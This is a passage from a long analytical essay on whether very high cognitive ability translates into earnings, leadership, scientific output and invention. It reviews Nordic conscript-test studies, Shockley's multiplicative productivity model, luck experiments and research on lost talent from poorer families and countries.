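A plateau in the ability of top earners, whatever its cause, would not mean that greater ability stops bringing higher earnings. How able top earners are is a separate question from how much very able people earn, and the answers can seem to contradict each other. In this invented example, 10,000 men fall into three groups by ability.

| Ability | Men | Earn €60,000 to €120,000 | Earn more than €120,000 |
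|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 SD above average | 8,400 | 420 | 42 |
| 1 to 2 SDs above average | 1,400 | 280 | 28 |
| More than 2 SDs above average | 200 | 80 | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 | 780 | 78 |

In this example, the ablest men are eight times as likely as the least able to earn more than €120,000 (4%, against 0.5%). But men earning above €120,000 have the same mix of ability as men earning between €60,000 and €120,000, with about 10% of each coming from the ablest group. Their average ability is therefore the same, and a graph of ability against pay would be flat above €60,000. Ability helps men reach €60,000 but doesn't make those who reach it more likely to double it. That would be an important fact about top pay, but at every level of ability, having more would still improve a man's chances of becoming rich.

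Terviö also plotted earnings by ability in the Finnish data. Average earnings rose with ability at every percentile, slightly more steeply near the top. Between the ages of 35 and 45, men in the top 1% of ability spent 11% of their time among the top 1% of all Finnish wage earners, eleven times the rate for workers in general. Their advantage over other men their age must be smaller, since men in mid-career are more likely than younger workers to be at the top of the pay scale. Terviö cites research showing that inventors also become more common all the way up the Finnish ability scale.

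Wages are also only part of the income that ability predicts. Bastani and colleagues found that ability predicted Swedish men's income from capital, such as interest, dividends and gains on property and shares, about three times as strongly as it predicted their earnings from work. Differences in inheritance did not explain this, and abler men earned higher returns even on bank deposits. When brothers were compared, ability still predicted capital income more than twice as strongly as earnings. Because the largest fortunes consist of capital, not wages, both sides of the Nordic dispute may understate how able the very rich are. However, these results describe averages across the population, not the few people with enormous fortunes.

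None of these tests can identify the top tail in the narrower sense, because the highest score, a stanine of 9, covers everyone more than 1.75 SDs above the average (an IQ of about 126). A man whose ability puts him in the top 1 in 25 gets the same score as a man in the top 1 in 10,000.

### Swedish chief executives

Most top earners run nothing larger than a department or a medical practice. To study people who run companies, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015), in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, matched the army scores of 1.3 million Swedish men to the official register of company heads from 2004 to 2010. About 26,000 of the men had run a company with at least five employees. They counted a company as large if it had more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.2 billion) in assets.

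| Group | Average cognitive score (1 to 9) |
|---|---|
| All men | 5.2 |
| Chief executives of small companies | 6.0 |
| Lawyers | 6.7 |
| Engineers | 7.1 |
| Chief executives of large companies | 7.2 |
| Doctors | 7.5 |

The median head of a large Swedish company scored higher than 83% of men, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Only 17% of these executives were in the top 4%. Male doctors in Sweden were, on average, slightly abler than the men who headed the country's largest companies.

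The executives stood out more for their personality than for their cognitive ability. Army psychologists had interviewed each conscript and rated his willingness to take responsibility, persistence, emotional stability and initiative. The median head of a large company scored higher than 92% of men on this "non-cognitive" rating and was taller than 74% of them. Adams and colleagues then combined the rating with cognitive ability and height, weighting each by how well it predicted who would become a chief executive. The interview rating got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. The median head of a large company was in the top 5% on this combined measure.

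Too many men are in the top 5% for that alone to explain who gets the job. For every man who ran a large company, more than a hundred others in Swedish corporate management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company head but did not run a large company during those seven years. The three traits also explained only about a tenth of the pay premium for heads of large companies, who earned about 1,200% more than the average man. Experience, reputation, contacts or luck must determine which of the many qualified men boards choose, and an army test at 18 could not measure any of these.

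Family ownership weakens the link further. Heirs who ran a family company scored 0.27 SDs lower in cognitive ability than heads of other companies of the same size, and founders scored 0.23 SDs lower. Founders did not inherit their positions, so founding a company and being promoted to run one evidently select for somewhat different people.

Adams and colleagues divided chief executives into 250 groups by company size and found that average trait scores rose steadily with company size and pay, with no plateau. The curve for Swedish top earners in general is flat, even though both findings come from the same army tests. Both could be true if the best-paid executives score higher than other executives, but the top 1% of earners also includes many men in highly paid fields, such as finance, who score no higher than doctors earning half as much. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

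### Politicians and the American elite

Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the Swedish army scores to local councillors and members of parliament. On average, the politicians scored higher for both ability and leadership than the people they represented. They also scored higher than their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing cannot fully explain the difference. They came from a wide range of family backgrounds. Swedish voters and parties do seem to select for ability, but scoring above the general public does not show that the ablest Swedes go into politics.

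Estimates for the United States are much higher, but they come from a weaker method. In *Investigating America's Elite*, Jonathan Wai (2013) had no test scores for the chief executives, judges, billionaires and members of Congress he studied, so he treated attendance at one of the most selective universities as a sign of ability in the top 1%. Adams and colleagues report that, by this measure, 38.6% of Fortune 500 chief executives were probably in the top 1%.

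The Swedish figures make that hard to accept at face value. If 17% of the heads of large Swedish companies are in the top 4%, a bell curve would put about one in twenty of them in the top 1%, not two in five. Fortune 500 companies are larger, and Adams and colleagues find abler executives in larger companies, so some difference is likely. But roughly half the students at a selective university score below its average, and those admitted as athletes or as the children of graduates or donors may score well below it. These are also the students whose families could best help them to the top of a company. A degree from a famous university is partly a measure of ability, but it is also an advantage that could help explain a graduate's success apart from ability.

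Even by Wai's figure, most very able people are not in the elite. If 38.6% of the 500 chief executives are in the top 1% in ability, that group holds 193 of the posts, nearly 39 times its share of the population. But the top 1% of American adults is about 2.6 million people, so only about one in 13,500 of them would hold such a post at any moment.

### Whether a leader can be too clever

One possible reason the most able people rarely lead is that others do not want to follow them, as Leta Hollingworth suspected. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Keith Simonton, 2017) tested this idea on middle managers in large private companies. The managers took a short intelligence test, and people who worked with them rated how they led. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

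Simonton had predicted a peak of this kind decades earlier. He reasoned that a leader needs to be cleverer than the group to solve its problems, but not so much cleverer that its members cannot follow the argument. The best IQ for a leader therefore depends on who is in the group, and 120 is not a limit for all groups. Physicists, for example, should be able to follow a cleverer leader than a sales team could.

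The study also relied on colleagues' ratings of how managers behaved, and a manager they found remote might still have made better decisions. Few middle managers have IQs far above 120, so the falling part of the curve depends on a small number of people. The data on Swedish chief executives can't show whether the decline is real, because most of them scored below the supposed peak. The study gives a reasonable explanation of why a very clever person might struggle to win over a group of ordinary ability, but it does not show that organizations do worse under such people.

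Outside leadership, there is little sign that ability ever becomes a handicap. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) used four long-running studies that tested more than 48,000 young Americans and Britons and followed them into adulthood. They checked whether a curve that could flatten or turn down at high scores predicted many outcomes in education, work, health and social life better than a straight line did. Most outcomes either improved with ability in a nearly straight line or had almost no relation to it. The curve rarely predicted better, and where it did, the bend usually did not appear in the other studies. They found no threshold above which more ability stopped helping.

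This is strong evidence against a general threshold at an IQ of 120, since the samples would have contained thousands of people above that level, but much weaker evidence about extreme ability. A representative sample of 48,000 people includes about 480 from the top 1% and only about five from the top 1 in 10,000, so a sharp bend in the curve at an IQ of 150 would hardly have affected the results.

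## How ability combines with other traits and with luck

Achievements don't cluster around the average the way IQ scores do. Even in SMPY's most selective cohort, a few people produced much of the total output. If ability follows a bell curve, something must widen the differences between people as ability turns into achievement.

### How unequal output is

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers that individual chemists and physicists had published. The number of people with *n* papers was about 1/*n*² of the number with one, as Coile (1977) explains in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*. This pattern became known as Lotka's law. For every 100 people with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. About 60% of authors publish only once.

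Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, reexamined the paper counts for 6,891 senior authors in chemistry from 1907 to 1916. The most prolific had 346 papers, but Lotka's law still predicts too many highly prolific chemists. It implies that about 42 had at least 100 papers, while the curve that Smolinsky found to fit better, which bends down at high counts, implies about five. Because the counts cover only ten years, some authors with one paper were probably just starting or ending their careers. Coile adds that the law does not apply to the humanities, although other researchers had claimed that it did.

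### Shockley's eight factors

William Shockley, one of the two future laureates whom Terman had turned away, reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957) that some people in these laboratories published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ much less in how fast they can run a mile or speak.

Shockley's explanation was that a person must clear several hurdles in a row to publish a paper. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, lists the eight he named. A scientist has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with any changes required for publication. If each hurdle has its own probability of success, a person's output is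 proportional to the product of all eight.

Someone who is 50% better than average at each of the eight will produce about 26 times the average output, because the advantages multiply (1.5⁸ ≈ 26). A weakness can also cancel out a strength. A scientist who is ten times better than average at finding problems but only a tenth as likely to finish a paper will publish no more than the average scientist.

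Pay varies much less than output. According to the blog post, Shockley observed that the best researcher in a laboratory might earn 50% to 100% more than the average one while producing at least ten times as much. This is one reason not to treat the earnings curves in the Nordic studies as measures of output.

Shockley inferred the eight hurdles from the distribution of publication rates, and he offered other explanations for it too. He found that the logarithm of these rates roughly follows a bell curve, as it would if many independent factors multiplied together. Other processes can produce the same curve, so it does not prove that there are eight factors or that these are the right ones.

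### Four standard deviations above average

Under Shockley's model, people who are exceptional in only one respect may not have exceptional output. The model treats output as a product of eight factors, so the logarithm of a person's output is the sum of eight numbers. Suppose that cognitive ability is one of these numbers, that each has an SD of 1, and that none is related to any other. Their sum then has an SD of √8, or about 2.83, and ability correlates with the sum at 1/√8, or about 0.35.

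A woman who is 4 SDs above average in ability and average in the other seven factors has a total of 4, which is 4/2.83 = 1.41 SDs above the average total. This puts her at about the 92nd percentile of output, with one person in 13 producing more than she does. If each SD on a factor multiplies output by 1.5, she produces about five times as much as a typical person. Someone only one SD above average on all eight factors produces 26 times as much as a typical person, and about one person in 430 produces more.

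Few people are exactly average in everything else. If the other seven factors vary as they do in the population, about one in six people at her level of ability will be in the top 1% of output, and about one in 15 will be in the bottom half.

The model predicts that about 16% of people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability will reach any level of output that 1% of the population reaches, such as holding a patent. That is close to the actual patent rate in SMPY's group but well above the rate in Duke's. The model also predicts that about 24% will earn doctorates, far fewer than did in either group. A correlation between 0.4 and 0.5 would fit the doctorates better, perhaps because universities admit students partly by test scores, while patent offices don't consider them.

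The model fits less well when the comparison starts with the most productive people and looks at their ability. It implies that the most productive 1 in 10,000 people have an average IQ of only about 121. Anne Roe's eminent scientists scored far higher than that, even allowing for her rough conversion to IQs. Ability must therefore explain more than one-eighth of the variation in scientific output, perhaps because people need a good deal of ability to become scientists at all.

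### Which assumptions matter

The 92nd-percentile estimate depends heavily on the assumption that ability is one of eight equal and unrelated factors. The last column of this table gives the typical rank of someone 4 SDs above average in ability under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Correlation of ability with log output | Typical percentile of output |
|---|---|---|
| Eight equal, independent factors | 0.35 | 92.1 |
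| Four equal, independent factors | 0.50 | 97.7 |
| Eight equal factors, each pair correlated at 0.2 | 0.55 | 98.6 |
| Ability counts double, with seven other independent factors | 0.60 | 99.2 |
| Ability determines three of the eight factors | 0.80 | 99.9 |

The last row is plausible for science. Thinking of a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and writing adequately all seem to depend on cognitive ability, but submitting a paper and putting up with referees probably depend on it much less.

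If the factors are correlated, very able people benefit because they tend to have other strengths too. At a correlation of 0.2, people 4 SDs above the mean in ability would average 0.8 SDs above it in each of the other seven factors. But someone with the same ability who was only average in the rest would fall to about the 82nd percentile, because more people would be strong in everything.

None of these versions has a threshold. Each further SD of ability multiplies output by the same factor, whether the person starts at an IQ of 100 or 145, so the absolute gains get larger as ability rises. The model explains how returns to ability can continue at the highest levels while most of the ablest people still have fairly ordinary careers.

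### Drive, working time and interest

The best evidence on traits other than ability comes from ratings made before people's careers began. For example, ratings from Swedish army interviews predicted who would become a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. These traits may matter more for chief executives than for mathematicians, because chief executives have to manage people.

Conscientiousness also predicted lifetime earnings among Terman's men. Parents' and wives' ratings of the men's perseverance are weaker evidence, because a wife who had watched her husband succeed might well have called him persevering for that reason.

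Working time fits Shockley's model, since someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 has a 50% advantage, the size of one factor in his example. Hours can't vary much more than that among people with full-time jobs, so they alone can't explain a fiftyfold difference in output. But having no time for professional work can explain why a very able person produced nothing in public life, because the product is zero if any factor is zero. Most of Terman's women had no full-time job in midlife, and no amount of ability could make up for that in a count of professional achievements.

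The effect of interest is harder to isolate. SMPY's participants tended to enter fields that suited their strongest ability, but their interest in a field may have either led to that ability or resulted from it. Some of Terman's less successful men had not wanted competitive careers. It would be wrong to attribute their careers to a lack of ability, or to assume that they could have chosen to care about promotion.

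Persistence after rejection gets little attention in studies of gifted children. According to the blog post on Shockley, his last two hurdles are about dealing with rejection, and at one university the researcher with the most grants had also had the most applications turned down. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests one way persistence and luck combine, because someone who applies more often has more chances to be lucky.

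### Success that breeds success

Readers of the same post proposed cumulative advantage, which sociologists also call the Matthew effect, as an alternative to the hurdles explanation. A scientist whose first paper does well gets a better job, more money and more capable students, which all make the next paper more likely to do well. This can turn a small early difference, even one due to chance, into a very large one.

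Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues used the idea to explain why a few stars produce so much in many kinds of work. They analyzed 229 datasets on about 625,000 people in occupations including research, entertainment, politics, sport, sales and manufacturing. Some researchers hope to identify the process from the exact shape of the distribution. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley link each of four families of curve to its own mechanism, and the curve that Shockley found to what they call proportionate differentiation. But that curve could come either from hurdles that reflect lasting personal traits or from growth that builds on earlier success, and these explanations have very different implications for how much ability matters.

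Separating ability from luck would require running the same career several times. Nobody can do that with people, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did it with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

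The researchers measured each song's quality, or at least its appeal to that audience, by counting downloads among people who had not seen how often others downloaded it. In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than when people chose independently. The hits also differed from one world to another. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and success became more unequal and harder to predict.

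Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most between worlds, so luck affected those songs most.

*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) then tested whether false popularity could become real by reversing the songs' true popularity ranking in a similar market with 12,207 participants. Most songs that wrongly appeared popular or unpopular later became so, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

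Luck probably matters less in a scientific career than in the success of a song. Scientists can test one another's results, while listeners choosing a free song have little reason to check whether the crowd is right. A scientist who has one good paper overlooked can also write another. However, the song experiments had no marketing or critics, and Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets.

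### When the best work comes

The network scientist Roberta Sinatra and her colleagues studied whether luck affects where a scientist's most-cited paper falls among her publications. In 2016 they reported that it is equally likely to be any of them. If she publishes 50 papers, there is a 20% chance that it will be among the first ten. Scientists may have their greatest success while young because they publish more papers then. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) confirms the pattern in a wider range of fields.

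Sinatra's team found that the timing of scientific success is random, but that there are large and lasting differences between scientists in how much impact their work has. In their model, a paper's impact is Q × p, where Q differs between scientists but stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is luck, which varies randomly from paper to paper. *Author Impact* (2020) gives the formula for Q. It averages the logarithms of the citations to all of a scientist's papers, subtracts the average logarithm of p, and converts the result back from a logarithm. One famous paper among many weak ones is therefore not enough for a high Q.

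In this model, luck matters much more for a single paper than for a whole career, because good and bad draws partly cancel out over many papers. But a scientist's best paper depends on her luckiest draw, and writing more papers gives her more draws. Historic reputations often rest on one discovery, so they should depend more on luck than a career average does.

Whether Q measures ability is much less clear. Nobody gave these scientists an IQ test, and a high Q could come from a famous university, a popular topic or well-placed friends. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that Q need not reflect talent at all. It builds on a model in which a scientist writing a paper cites a few existing papers at random and copies some of their references, so papers that already have many citations gain more. The original model contradicted Sinatra's findings, but an improved version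 could account for them.

Q may not stay constant either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) proposes that people have periods in which their Q is higher than usual. This is compatible with the finding that the best work can come at any point in a career, if a streak can also begin at any point.

### The "talent versus luck" simulation

The boldest claim for luck comes from *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018), which simulated 1,000 people over a 40-year working life. Each person has a fixed talent between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1, and starts with 10 units of capital. Lucky and unlucky events move around at random. An unlucky event halves the capital of any person it hits. A lucky event doubles it only if the person manages to use the opportunity, which happens with a probability equal to their talent.

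In one run, the richest agent finished with 2,560 units of capital and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented agent, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. The richest 20 agents held 44% of the total. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that the most talented people almost never reach the greatest success, because luckier people of moderate talent overtake them.

The rules of the simulation largely guarantee this result. Talent cannot make lucky events more frequent or more valuable, and it does not protect against unlucky ones. Each agent meets an average of about 1.35 lucky events in 40 years. Raising talent by two standard deviations, from 0.6 to 0.8, lets an agent use only 0.27 more of them on average. That raises capital by about a fifth in a typical career, while one extra unlucky event halves it. If talented agents could find more lucky events or avoid some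 unlucky ones, talent would matter more. The simulation can't show which set of rules is closer to real life, because its rules are assumptions rather than estimates from real careers.

Pluchino and colleagues also confuse the chance that the richest agent is very talented with the chance that a very talented agent becomes the richest. Over 10,000 runs, the richest agent's talent averaged 0.667, and very talented agents were seldom the richest. The researchers take this as proof that luck matters more than talent at the top. But agents with talent above 0.8 make up only 2.3% of the population and, by the curve the researchers fitted to those runs, about 7% of the winners. Their chance of coming first is therefore about three times the average, and an agent's chance keeps rising with talent over nearly the whole range. The researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that talented individuals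 have better prospects.

They also wrongly cite the music market study by Salganik and colleagues as showing that a song's success was unrelated to its quality. The study found a positive relation.

The paper also recommends spreading research money widely. Without funding, 32% of agents with a talent above 0.7 finish with more capital than they started with. Giving every agent one unit every five years raises this to 69%, while giving five units to the most successful quarter raises it only to 41%. However, the measure is biased towards equal grants, because about 16% of agents meet no events and would otherwise finish with exactly the 10 units they began with. A single extra unit makes them count as successes even if they do nothing with it.

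## How opportunity and choice decide whether ability is used

In the "talent versus luck" simulation, every agent starts with the same capital and has the same chance of a lucky event, whereas real children have different parents, schools and countries. Three large studies estimate how much these differences matter among people with similar test scores, two by counting patents and one by counting mathematical papers.

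### Inventors in America

In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. The researchers also had mathematics scores from third grade, when most pupils are eight or nine, for children who had attended New York City's public schools.

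Children at the top of their third-grade class were much more likely than others to become inventors, but only if they came from high-income families. Comparing children with equal scores removed less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from the richest fifth of families and everyone else.

That estimate could be too high or too low. A child's score at eight is an imperfect guide to her later ability, and rich and poor children with the same score will regress towards different averages. If the two groups differed by 0.6 SDs on average and early scores correlated with later ability at 0.7 within each group, rich and poor children with equal scores at eight would still differ by about 0.18 SDs later, so some of the remaining gap would reflect ability. But eight-year-olds' scores already depend partly on their homes and schools, so allowing for scores also removes some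 of the effect of opportunity. By the eighth grade, scores explained about half of the gap, because richer children had pulled further ahead.

Bell and colleagues call the missing inventors "lost Einsteins". They calculate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from lower-income families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families. This estimate is more an upper limit than a forecast, because it counts the whole gap as lost talent, including any part due to ability or preference. It also leaves out what these people do instead of inventing.

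Bell and colleagues found that women and people from poorer families were just as scarce among the most-cited inventors as among inventors in general. If only the weaker candidates had given up, those who did become inventors should have been unusually good, and therefore better represented among the most-cited. The finding suggests that some of those who could have become inventors but did not would have done important work.

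### Inventors in Finland

*Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) studied 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981, of whom 9,844 had become inventors by 2013. Children of high-income parents were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the lowest-income parents. The gap was similar to that in the United States, even though Finland has lower income inequality, more social mobility, and universities that charge little or nothing.

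The Finnish army's tests measured the ability of many of the men. The researchers used the visuospatial part, in which conscripts choose the missing piece of a pattern, because schooling probably affects it least. Terviö, who studied the earnings of Finnish men, estimates from their figure that about 7% of men with the top score became inventors, compared with under 1% of those below the median. The rate for all men was 1.2%.

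Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) report in *The social origins and IQ of inventors* that men from rich families are more likely to become inventors than men from poor families, but that this gap is much smaller among men with similar IQ scores and similarly educated parents. IQ accounted for 66% of what their model could explain about who became an inventor, and parental education for 16%, according to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017). Parental education was the largest factor in becoming a doctor (40%) or a lawyer (53%). These are shares of what the model explains, and most differences between people may lie outside it, since about 93% of the men with the top score never became inventors.

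Aghion's team also compared brothers, who share their parents' income and education, and found that the brother with the higher IQ was still more likely to invent. The blog Infoproc (2017) takes this as evidence that ability matters more than shared family environment. It adds that successful parents also pass on genetic advantages, so a graph of patents against family income exaggerates the effect of the home. The comparison does show that the link between IQ and inventing isn't just a product of family background, but it cannot show how either brother would have done in a different home.

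To isolate the effect of parents' education, Aghion and colleagues used the distance from each parent's birthplace to the nearest university when the parent was 19. Young people who live near a university are more likely to get a degree, even if they are no more able than those who live farther away. If distance affects the next generation only through the parents' education, comparing the two groups' children shows the effect of that education. The estimated effect was large. Because city families differ from country families in other ways, the researchers accounted for differences between municipalities and used the opening of new universities. The estimate applies mainly to families in which distance determined whether a parent got a degree.

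In Finland, the gap in invention rates between men and women was nearly as large as the gap between rich and poor families. 0.15% of women were inventors, an eighth of the rate for men. If women had invented as often as men, Finland would have had nearly 80% more inventors.

### Mathematicians from poorer countries

The patent studies cover people within one country. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, compared countries by following teenagers who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where national teams work on the same six very hard problems. They tracked thousands of participants from 1981 to 2000, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Misallocation of International Math Talent* (2018). Participants were more likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, become highly cited and even win a Fields Medal with every extra point they scored.

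Participants from low-income countries later published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same scores. Their papers received about a third fewer citations each on average, perhaps because these participants had less help and weaker colleagues, or because fewer people read work from little-known departments.

Agarwal and Gaule note in their appendix that a high score might itself help a career, by building confidence or helping someone get into a better university. This would make scores look like a better measure of talent than they are. But it would not explain the difference between countries unless the same score helped careers more in rich countries than in poor ones, which would itself be a difference in opportunity.

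Equal scores may not mean equal talent either. A teenager who reached a given score with little coaching is probably abler than one who needed years of it, so the true loss may be larger if poorer countries coach less. But some poorer countries train their teams intensively, which would have the opposite effect. The study also includes only teenagers who competed in the Olympiad, so it misses gifted children whose schools had never heard of it.

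| | Bell and colleagues | Aghion and colleagues | Agarwal and Gaule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of ability | Mathematics test at 8 or 9 | Army pattern test at about 20 | Olympiad score as a teenager |
| Comparison | Richest fifth of families and everyone else | Richer and poorer families | Rich and low-income countries |
| Outcome | Patents | Patents | Mathematical research |
| Gap at equal ability | More than two-thirds of the original gap | Much smaller than the original gap | 34% fewer publications, 56% fewer citations |

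Part of the remaining gap reflects talent used in work that researchers did not count. A Finn with the top score might write software or treat patients without ever filing a patent, and a former Olympiad star might build a company in Hanoi. These people do not necessarily contribute less overall.

### How opportunity works

Exposure to inventors seems to matter because a child who knows one learns that such work exists, what to study for it and whom to ask for a first job. Bell and colleagues found that children who moved at a young age to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors. They also tended to work in the same technology as the inventors around them. People who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, tended to patent in that field.

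Girls were more likely to invent in a given field if they grew up near women who invented in that field, while nearby male inventors made no difference. A good local school could explain why an area produces more inventors, but it would not easily explain why it produces inventors of one particular kind. The researchers estimate that the gap between the sexes in invention would halve if girls met as many female inventors as boys meet male ones.

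Schools affect who can continue in education. Finland used to sort pupils into separate tracks, and some of its schools charged fees. University-educated parents presumably found it easier to get a child onto the academic track. Comprehensive schools replaced this system in the 1970s, and Aghion and colleagues found that parental education then had a much weaker effect on who became an inventor. They conclude that the reform reduced the number of "lost Einsteins and Marie Curies". Pupils from the new schools were younger when the records ended in 2013 and had had less time to invent anything, so a fair comparison has to allow for age.

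Money may matter mostly because it buys education. Aghion and colleagues cite research on the United States around 1940, which found that the sons of richer fathers were much more likely to become inventors, but that this advantage disappeared among people with the same amount of schooling. Even where tuition is free, family money can support someone through years of badly paid training or a project that fails.

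Migration can give a talented person better-known supervisors, more colleagues in her field and larger grants than she would have at home, and cumulative advantage can then widen her lead over an equally able student who stayed. To move, she needs a university place, money to live on and a visa. Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science*, report that Olympiad medallists who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive as those who moved to other countries, even after accounting for their teenage scores. Some of this difference must come from selection, because American universities pick the students who already look most promising at 18 or 22, and a score from age 16 does not measure everything they look for. The cost of studying abroad kept many other medallists from moving, particularly those from developing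 countries.

### Children who skipped grades

Even in a rich country, a very able child may not get suitable teaching. In *Exceptionally Gifted Children*, Gross (2006) followed 60 young Australians with IQs of 160 or more for twenty years. Some schools let them skip several grades, while others kept them with children their own age.

Most of those who had skipped at least two grades were very satisfied with their lives. They had often taken research degrees at leading universities and had good friendships and relationships. Those who had skipped one grade or none tended to choose less demanding university courses and were less satisfied, and many found it hard to make friends. The pattern was similar in Leta Hollingworth's New York study, where the children who skipped three or more grades did better academically and had happier social lives, according to Davidson Gifted's *Tips for Parents*.

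Schools did not choose at random which of these children skipped grades. A school is more likely to move a child up if she seems mature, gets on with older children and has parents who keep asking. Such a child might have been happier and more successful at 25 whatever grade she was in at 10. With only 60 people, the study also allows few comparisons between children who were alike in all these ways.

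A much larger study, *Academic Acceleration in Gifted Youth and Fruitless Concerns Regarding Psychological Well-Being* (Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020), found no such difference in happiness. It covered 1,636 members of SMPY's first three cohorts, tracked for more than 35 years. How much they had accelerated was unrelated to their psychological well-being at about age 50. Vanderbilt University's *Academic acceleration has no negative long-term effects on the psychological well-being* (2020) reports the same result for the graduate students SMPY recruited in 1992.

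Both studies count against the common fear that skipping grades harms children, but only Gross found that it made them happier. The SMPY participants who skipped no grades may have been better off than their Australian counterparts, since most could take summer courses or study single subjects early. Wai (2014) argues that gifted children need the right overall "dose" of advanced education, which different combinations of programmes can provide. On that view, Gross's unhappiest participants were unhappy because they had almost no suitable advanced education, and skipping a grade was only one possible remedy. The SMPY result is about well-being, so it does not contradict the studies that found more creative work among gifted children who had accelerated.

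### What able people want

Opportunity makes a difference only if people choose to use it, and they vary in how much they want to work. Participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) reported how many hours a week they would be willing to work in their ideal job. Some would not work more than 40, while others would work more than 60. Over a 30-year career, working 60 hours a week instead of 40 adds the equivalent of 15 years of 40-hour weeks.

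Highly able men and women also tend to have different priorities. Ferriman, Lubinski and Benbow (2009) surveyed 275 men and 255 women from SMPY's graduate-student cohort at 25 and 35, and compared them with 265 men and 84 women from the top 1 in 10,000. On average, men in both groups cared more about pay, taking risks, creating something with a high impact and being recognized as the best in their field, while women cared more about family, friends, community and time outside work.

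These differences were larger among parents than among people without children. Among the graduate students, they had also grown between ages 25 and 35, apparently because mothers' priorities had changed. That makes it hard to separate choice from circumstance. A mother may say on a questionnaire that she wants a 30-hour week because she prefers it, or because her husband works 60 hours and they have no good childcare.

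Because of custom and prejudice, few women in Terman's study had a real choice about how to use their ability. Preferences still matter without such barriers, for men as well as women. Many of the men in SMPY did not want to work 60 hours a week either.

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell surveyed the two oldest SMPY cohorts at around age 50 and found that both men and women were generally content with how their lives had turned out. A brilliant family doctor who likes her patients and goes home at five has not failed by her own standards, but her choice helps explain why the most able people have less influence than their test scores might suggest. Test scores do not measure the decades of ambition needed to run a large company or a government.

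### Whether opportunity outweighs ability

Very able women in SMPY earned doctorates at six times the rate of those in Terman's study, which is the best evidence for the claim that opportunity outweighs ability. But ability also matters a great deal among people with similar opportunities, as comparisons between Finnish brothers and between quarters of SMPY's top 1% show.

Whether ability or opportunity matters more depends on how much each varies in the population studied. If every child in a country had the same schooling, schooling would explain none of the differences in who became an inventor, even if the schools were terrible and nearly all the country's talent went to waste. Finland's 66% for IQ therefore partly reflects how equal Finland already was, and the figure could be very different in a poorer or more unequal country.

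The effects of ability and opportunity could add together or multiply. In this invented example, ability multiplies a child's chance of becoming an inventor by eight, and opportunity multiplies it by four.

| Inventors per 10,000 children | Little opportunity | Good opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of ability | 40 | 160 |
| Everyone else | 5 | 20 |

High ability alone adds 35 inventors per 10,000 children, and good opportunity alone adds 15. Together they add 155, so more than two-thirds of the combined gain depends on having both. The real data fit this pattern better than simple addition. In New York, high scores helped rich children much more than poor ones, and in Finland, Aghion and colleagues found that a high IQ made more difference for the sons of richer fathers. "Both are needed" is therefore closer to the truth than "opportunity outweighs ability", although there are exceptions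 such as Michael Faraday, who had very little schooling.

The example also shows who would benefit if opportunity spread. If a million children with little opportunity were all given a good one, the chance of becoming an inventor would rise eight times as much for each child in the top 1% as for each of the others. But the top 1% is only 10,000 children, who would supply 120 of the new inventors, while the other 990,000 would supply 1,485. The 120 could still produce most of the value if the best inventions come mainly from the most able people.

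## What one outstanding person changes and what groups achieve

Someone who makes a brilliant invention changes little if somebody else would have made it a month later. Counts of patents and doctorates show who did the work, but not what the world would have lacked if that person had chosen another career.

A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. It can be much smaller than their career suggests. A surgeon who saves 50 lives a year adds only one if the next applicant for her post would have saved 49. It can also be larger, since a researcher with few publications may have given colleagues the ideas for theirs.

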